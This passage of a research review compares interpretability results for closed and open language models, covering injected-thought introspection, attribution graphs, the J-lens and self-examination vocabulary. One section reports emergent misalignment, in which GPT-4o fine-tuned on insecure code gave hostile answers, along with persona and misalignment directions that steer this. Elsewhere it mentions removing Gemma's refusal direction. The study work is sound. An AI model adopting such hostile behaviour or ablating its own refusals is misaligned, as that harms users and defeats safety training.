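Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best steering strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Base models did no better than expected from their false-alarm rate.

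An independent researcher then tried the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and got no successes in 400 trials. The trials tested two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, with five strengths and 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt version. Weak injections left the text coherent but the concept didn't appear in it, while strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, perhaps together with the scale of its largest models.

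However, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) had tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts at eight layers and found that it often detected injections. The table adds that paper's results for Qwen3-235B and the results for Gemma 3 27B from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms | Injection layer |
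|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 | About two-thirds deep |
| Llama 3.1 405B, failed attempt | – | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 | 84 of 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | 30 of 126 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% at its best layer | 13.9% at its best layer | 0 of 30 | 30 for detecting, 70 for naming |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | 37 of 62 |

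The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent replies, averaged over several injection strengths, and didn't require the model to report the injection before naming the concept.

The choice of layer probably explains most of the conflicting results on Llama. The failed attempt used layer 84 because it is about two-thirds of the way through the model, as in Claude, and its extra tests covered layers 70, 90 and 100. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Llama did best at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through, and detection fell to 4.3% at layer 70. At layer 80, Llama named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time (0.993^400 ≈ 0.06), and the failed attempt applied a stricter standard to only two concepts. It also used reduced numerical precision, which may have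 disturbed the activations.

The failure is therefore weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability, but good evidence that the best layer in one model can't reliably be inferred from the best layer in another. A researcher could make the same mistake by looking for a truth direction only at the depth where her proxy model had one.

### Whether detection is introspection

An injected vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers no to, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions closer to the original prompt. At many layers, injection made Qwen answer that another model had received a thought about as often as it answered that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30, where these rates differed, Qwen answered that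 it could feel it had hands in 29% of coherent replies at one injection strength. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes 16.3% of the time. Both rates were lower than the rate for the original question at that layer, so some detection remains after allowing for this bias, but less than the raw figures suggest.

It is also unclear whether a model that detects an injection can identify the injected concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, and that steering during the reply sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

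Two further experiments support this. When the researchers put the concept word into Llama's earlier turn, correct naming at layer 40 more than doubled, from 8.1% to 17.4%, while detection rose only from 28.7% to 36.5%. When they stopped steering Qwen before it began to reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections at layer 50 or later.

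Claude might work the same way. Lindsey reports that a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it falsely reported an injection. But those trials had no injected concept, so they don't show what Claude does when there is one. His success criteria combine detecting the concept with naming it, and he left open whether one mechanism does both.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more evidence that a model can have access to the concept. They added a steering vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection in the next turn. Any detection had to come from the keys and values the model had stored. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a document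 explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

When the model was given a list of nine concepts, its choices carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected one. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering could make the right option more probable without the model recognising anything.

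A logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal in Qwen around layers 58 to 62 of 64, which faded in the last two or three layers. The model's replies to the plain prompt would not have revealed it. But the prompt that brought it out in Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. A prompt tuned on an open proxy could therefore hide an ability in a closed target. The 20% for Claude also depends on how Lindsey worded his question.

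### A circuit in Gemma and none to compare it with

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects injections, using transcoders to break its feed-forward layers into features. In their account, many "evidence carrier" features just after the injection layer become active, with different carriers responding to different concepts. The carriers suppress a smaller set of "gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, which normally push the model towards answering no. Once the gates are suppressed enough, the model can report the injection.

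Interventions support this account. Resetting the main gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the top-ranked evidence carriers had only small effects on detection, as expected if many features each contribute a little.

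Two of their other results match what Lindsey saw in Claude. Neither Gemma's base version nor Claude's base models could distinguish injected from ordinary trials. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish checkpoints from each training stage, the ability first appeared after preference training, not after supervised fine-tuning. Outsiders can't check which stage produces it in Claude.

Refusal training also affects the result in both families, though the findings match less closely. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Some Claude versions trained to avoid refusals detected injections at rates well above their false-alarm rates, while others just raised many false alarms.

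This is the best mechanistic account of the behaviour in these studies, but Lindsey didn't try to identify the mechanism in Claude. The comparison can therefore support a claim about behaviour, and perhaps about the role of post-training, but not about a shared circuit. Claude might have gates and evidence carriers, or reach the same answers in another way.

Models can also learn the skill directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model until it could name injected concepts it hadn't seen in training. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of new concepts. These results show that an open transformer can have the ability. But a model that learned it from examples of the task may not do it the way Claude does, because Lindsey's models, as far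 as he reports, had no such training.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment and also found it, less often, in the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Outsiders could produce the behaviour in the closed model themselves because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models, whereas they can't run concept injection on a closed model.

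In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common.

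In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted average activations to get a "misalignment direction" from one harmful fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing that direction also suppressed misaligned answers in versions fine-tuned on other kinds of harmful data. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil" in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changes along these directions during fine-tuning predicted how strongly a model would show the trait.

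In all these models, researchers could find something linear that corresponded to the harmful behaviour and use it to change that behaviour. This is one of the strongest matches between closed and open models. A direction from one fine-tune also worked on models trained on other data. That doesn't follow just from the fact that subtracting the average activations of a good model from those of a bad one always gives some direction, and that undoing the difference naturally undoes some of the behaviour.

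It is less clear that the open models' directions are the same as OpenAI's persona feature. Each direction is a difference of averages, which can mix several features. If a direction were the sum of three equally strong features at right angles, its cosine similarity with each would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, and steering with it would change all three. OpenAI also reported several relevant persona features. A closer comparison would require applying an SAE to the same Qwen model before and after harmful fine-tuning and checking whether a feature for villainous characters accounts for most of the direction's effect.

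### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and small open models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", became active before it began the second line. Altering these features changed how the line ended, so the model had apparently planned its rhyme.

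In May 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a version of the tool for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its demonstrations show the same route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma, and the same kind of swap changes the answer. The intermediate step is present and the answer depends on it, which supports a claim about the algorithm, at least in outline.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on the poem task that Haiku had solved by planning. Gemma improvised instead, without choosing the final word in advance. On programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems.

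Size may explain the difference, since Gemma 2 2B is very small and planning may require more capacity. Training may also matter. Another possible cause is the tool: the graph describes a replacement model built from learned features, so a plan might not show up if none of those features suits the planned word. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large Haiku is, so the effect of size is hard to test from outside, but a researcher could repeat the poem task on a series of larger Gemma models and see whether planning appears.

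The two tasks also show how much the choice of example affects whether a replication appears to succeed. The open replication would have looked like a complete success if Anthropic had published only the Dallas prompt, but an outsider working with Gemma who had seen only the poem might have doubted the original finding or concluded that the mechanism is specific to Claude.

### Representations a model could put into words

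*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) argues that a small part of a language model's internal activity, the representations it could express in words, has a role similar to that of the global workspace some neuroscientists propose in people. People can use some of their mental activity for deliberate reasoning and speech, but most of the brain's work is not available to them in this way. Global workspace theory attributes this to a limited store of information that many processes share.

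To find these representations, the researchers use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike the ordinary logit lens, the J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to a state before decoding it. For each layer ℓ, it averages over many texts how a small change in that layer's state h(ℓ) affects the state at a later target layer. The result is a matrix J(ℓ), and the readout is

scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))

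where norm is the model's final rescaling and W contains the learned vectors for the tokens.

Suppose a state has two numbers and, ignoring rescaling, the second is the score for "spider". At a middle layer the state h is (2, 0), so the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers usually add the first number to the second, J has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and J · h is (2, 2). The J-lens therefore gives "spider" a score of 2, because it includes what the later layers usually add.

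Outsiders quickly applied the method to open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, demonstrated it on a Qwen model with the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top entry in its J-lens readout was "spiders". The site soon added ten more Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen models. *jspace lenses* provides fitted lenses for five open models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight and includes a variant that calculates the matrix differently.

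These releases show that the method carries over, which is the weakest of the five levels of claim. They provide little evidence of a workspace, because anyone with a model's weights can calculate how its middle layers affect its later ones, and the lens will always rank some words first. The spider example is better evidence, since "spider" wasn't in the question, but it is a single prompt. To show that Qwen uses the representation, researchers would have to replace "spider" with "ant" inside the model and check whether the answer changes from eight to six.

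Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more direct test, in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method does find something significant inside models, whether or not it is like a global workspace. It also says the workspace hypothesis led to useful predictions about the method, but warns against reading too much into explanations devised after the results were known. The evidence from open models therefore supports the representations more strongly than the workspace theory.

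The researcher might be able to use the J-lens to check her truth direction. If the direction is part of what a model could put into words, the readout at the full stop of a false statement might include words such as "false" or "wrong". If no such words appear, the direction could still exist outside what the model could put into words. Only the developer could run this check on a closed model.

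### Self-examination in Claude, ChatGPT and Grok

In the last case, an outsider saw the behaviour in closed models first and then looked for its mechanism in open ones, the reverse of the usual order. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, asked Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happens as they process the question "what are you?". Dadfar also asked them to invent words for what they found and gave them the option of finishing with one word that summed it up. The study included 145 runs. With a neutral prompt, all 34 final words described experience, such as "wondering". When the prompt described the model as statistical pattern-matching with no inner life, 91% of the 37 final words were mechanical, such as "process".

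All three closed models also used words such as "shimmer", "loop" and "resonance". Dadfar takes this as evidence against simple retrieval from training text, since models trained on different texts should use different words. But large models are trained on much of the same web text, and some may have been trained on each other's outputs, so we would expect them to share vocabulary anyway.

Dadfar studied the mechanism in Llama 3.1. Using the 8B model's activations on the word "glint", Dadfar computed a direction by subtracting the average when the model described light on a lake from the average when it examined itself. Steering along this direction moderately increased introspective vocabulary in both the 8B and 70B models. Steering the 8B model along a random direction didn't produce the same first-person language.

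The paper's main claim is that the words track what is happening inside the model. Over 50 runs of Llama 70B, those with more "loop" words also had activations whose size changed less from one token to the next, with a correlation of 0.44. In 25 descriptive texts about things such as roller coasters, the correlation was only 0.05. However, with so few runs, the difference between 0.44 and 0.05 could be chance. A standard test for comparing two correlations gives

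z = (0.472 − 0.050) / √(1/47 + 1/22) = 1.63

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. The word "pull", which the prompt itself used for each observation, correlated with the same measure almost as strongly as "loop", at 0.40.

The Qwen results are statistically stronger but less informative about a shared mechanism. In Qwen 2.5-32B, "mirror" words correlated at 0.62 with slow fluctuations in activation size, compared with −0.09 in descriptive texts. By the same test, z is about 3.2, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But both the word and the measure differ from those used in Llama. Dadfar did not extract a direction from Qwen or steer the model, so the causal evidence comes only from Llama.

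Dadfar acknowledges that the paper can't show that the mechanism in Llama is behind the behaviour of Claude and ChatGPT, or even that Qwen shares it. A researcher has the same problem when she sees a behaviour in a closed model and finds a direction for it in an open-weight proxy.

### How selection affects the record

These cases aren't a random sample of what happens when researchers compare closed and open models. Developers decide which findings to publish and have good reasons to choose clear and interesting ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Haiku. A mechanism that is easy to describe may also be more likely to exist in other models. If so, the published cases make transfer look more common than it is.

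Developers also leave out details that outsiders need to repeat the work. Lindsey gives the best injection layer only as a fraction of the model's depth, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of layers. The failed Llama attempt used a 405-billion-parameter model as the nearest match to Claude Opus, whose size is undisclosed. When such an attempt fails, it is hard to tell whether the phenomenon is missing or the settings are wrong.

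Failures are also less likely to be published. Among these studies, the only outright failure to reproduce the introspection result appeared as an informal post, while the successes became papers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all attempts succeed, and researchers publish 80% of successes and 20% of failures. Of every 100 attempts, 40 become published successes and 10 become published failures, so readers see an 80% success rate.

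The published studies are also selective. Macar and colleagues chose Gemma 3 27B because it did best on the task among open models of similar size. Lederman and Mahowald kept only the strengths at which Llama's peak detection rate was at least 25%, so we can't treat their 31.7% as the rate for a typical strength. These choices make sense for studying how an ability works, but not for estimating how many open models have it.

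Some of the replications also have links to Anthropic. Macar and colleagues include Lindsey and other Anthropic staff, Anthropic's fellows built the open circuit tool, and *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* was written at Anthropic's request. These links can improve a replication, because people who know the original method are more likely to get the settings right. But they also mean that fewer independent groups have checked the results than there are papers.

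Some biases make transfer look less common than it is. Outsiders often have smaller budgets, use compressed versions of models and test fewer settings, any of which can make them miss an effect that is there. A researcher who wants a fair estimate could choose the developer's finding, the open models and the criteria for success before running anything, and publish the result either way. The plan should include several layers and strengths, or it might repeat the mistake made with Llama.

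### What reproduced at which level of claim

In the table, "yes" means published results from both sides agree, and "partly" means they agree on some tasks or measures. For self-examination, no one has published activations from the closed models, so only behaviour can be compared.

| Phenomenon | Method | Behaviour | Information | Algorithm | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting injected concepts | Yes | Partly: open models detect injections, but naming is less reliable | Unclear: studies disagree on whether models have access to the concept | Unknown: a circuit in Gemma, none reported for Claude | No: the best layer is at a different relative depth in Llama |
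| Emergent misalignment | Partly: SAE features in GPT-4o, mostly average differences in open models | Yes | Yes: a linear representation in each | Partly: steering changes the behaviour in each, but the steps are unknown | Not tested |
| Two-step recall (Dallas to Austin) | Yes | Yes | Yes: Texas appears as an intermediate step | Yes, in outline | Not tested |
| Planning a rhyme | Yes | Yes | No sign of the planned word in Gemma 2 2B | No: Gemma improvises | Not applicable |
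| Verbalizable representations | Yes | Not the main claim | Partly: the spider example and Nanda's replication | Open | Not tested |
| Self-examination | Not possible on the closed models | Partly: similar vocabulary in closed and open models | Unknown | Unknown, and untested even between Llama and Qwen | Unknown |
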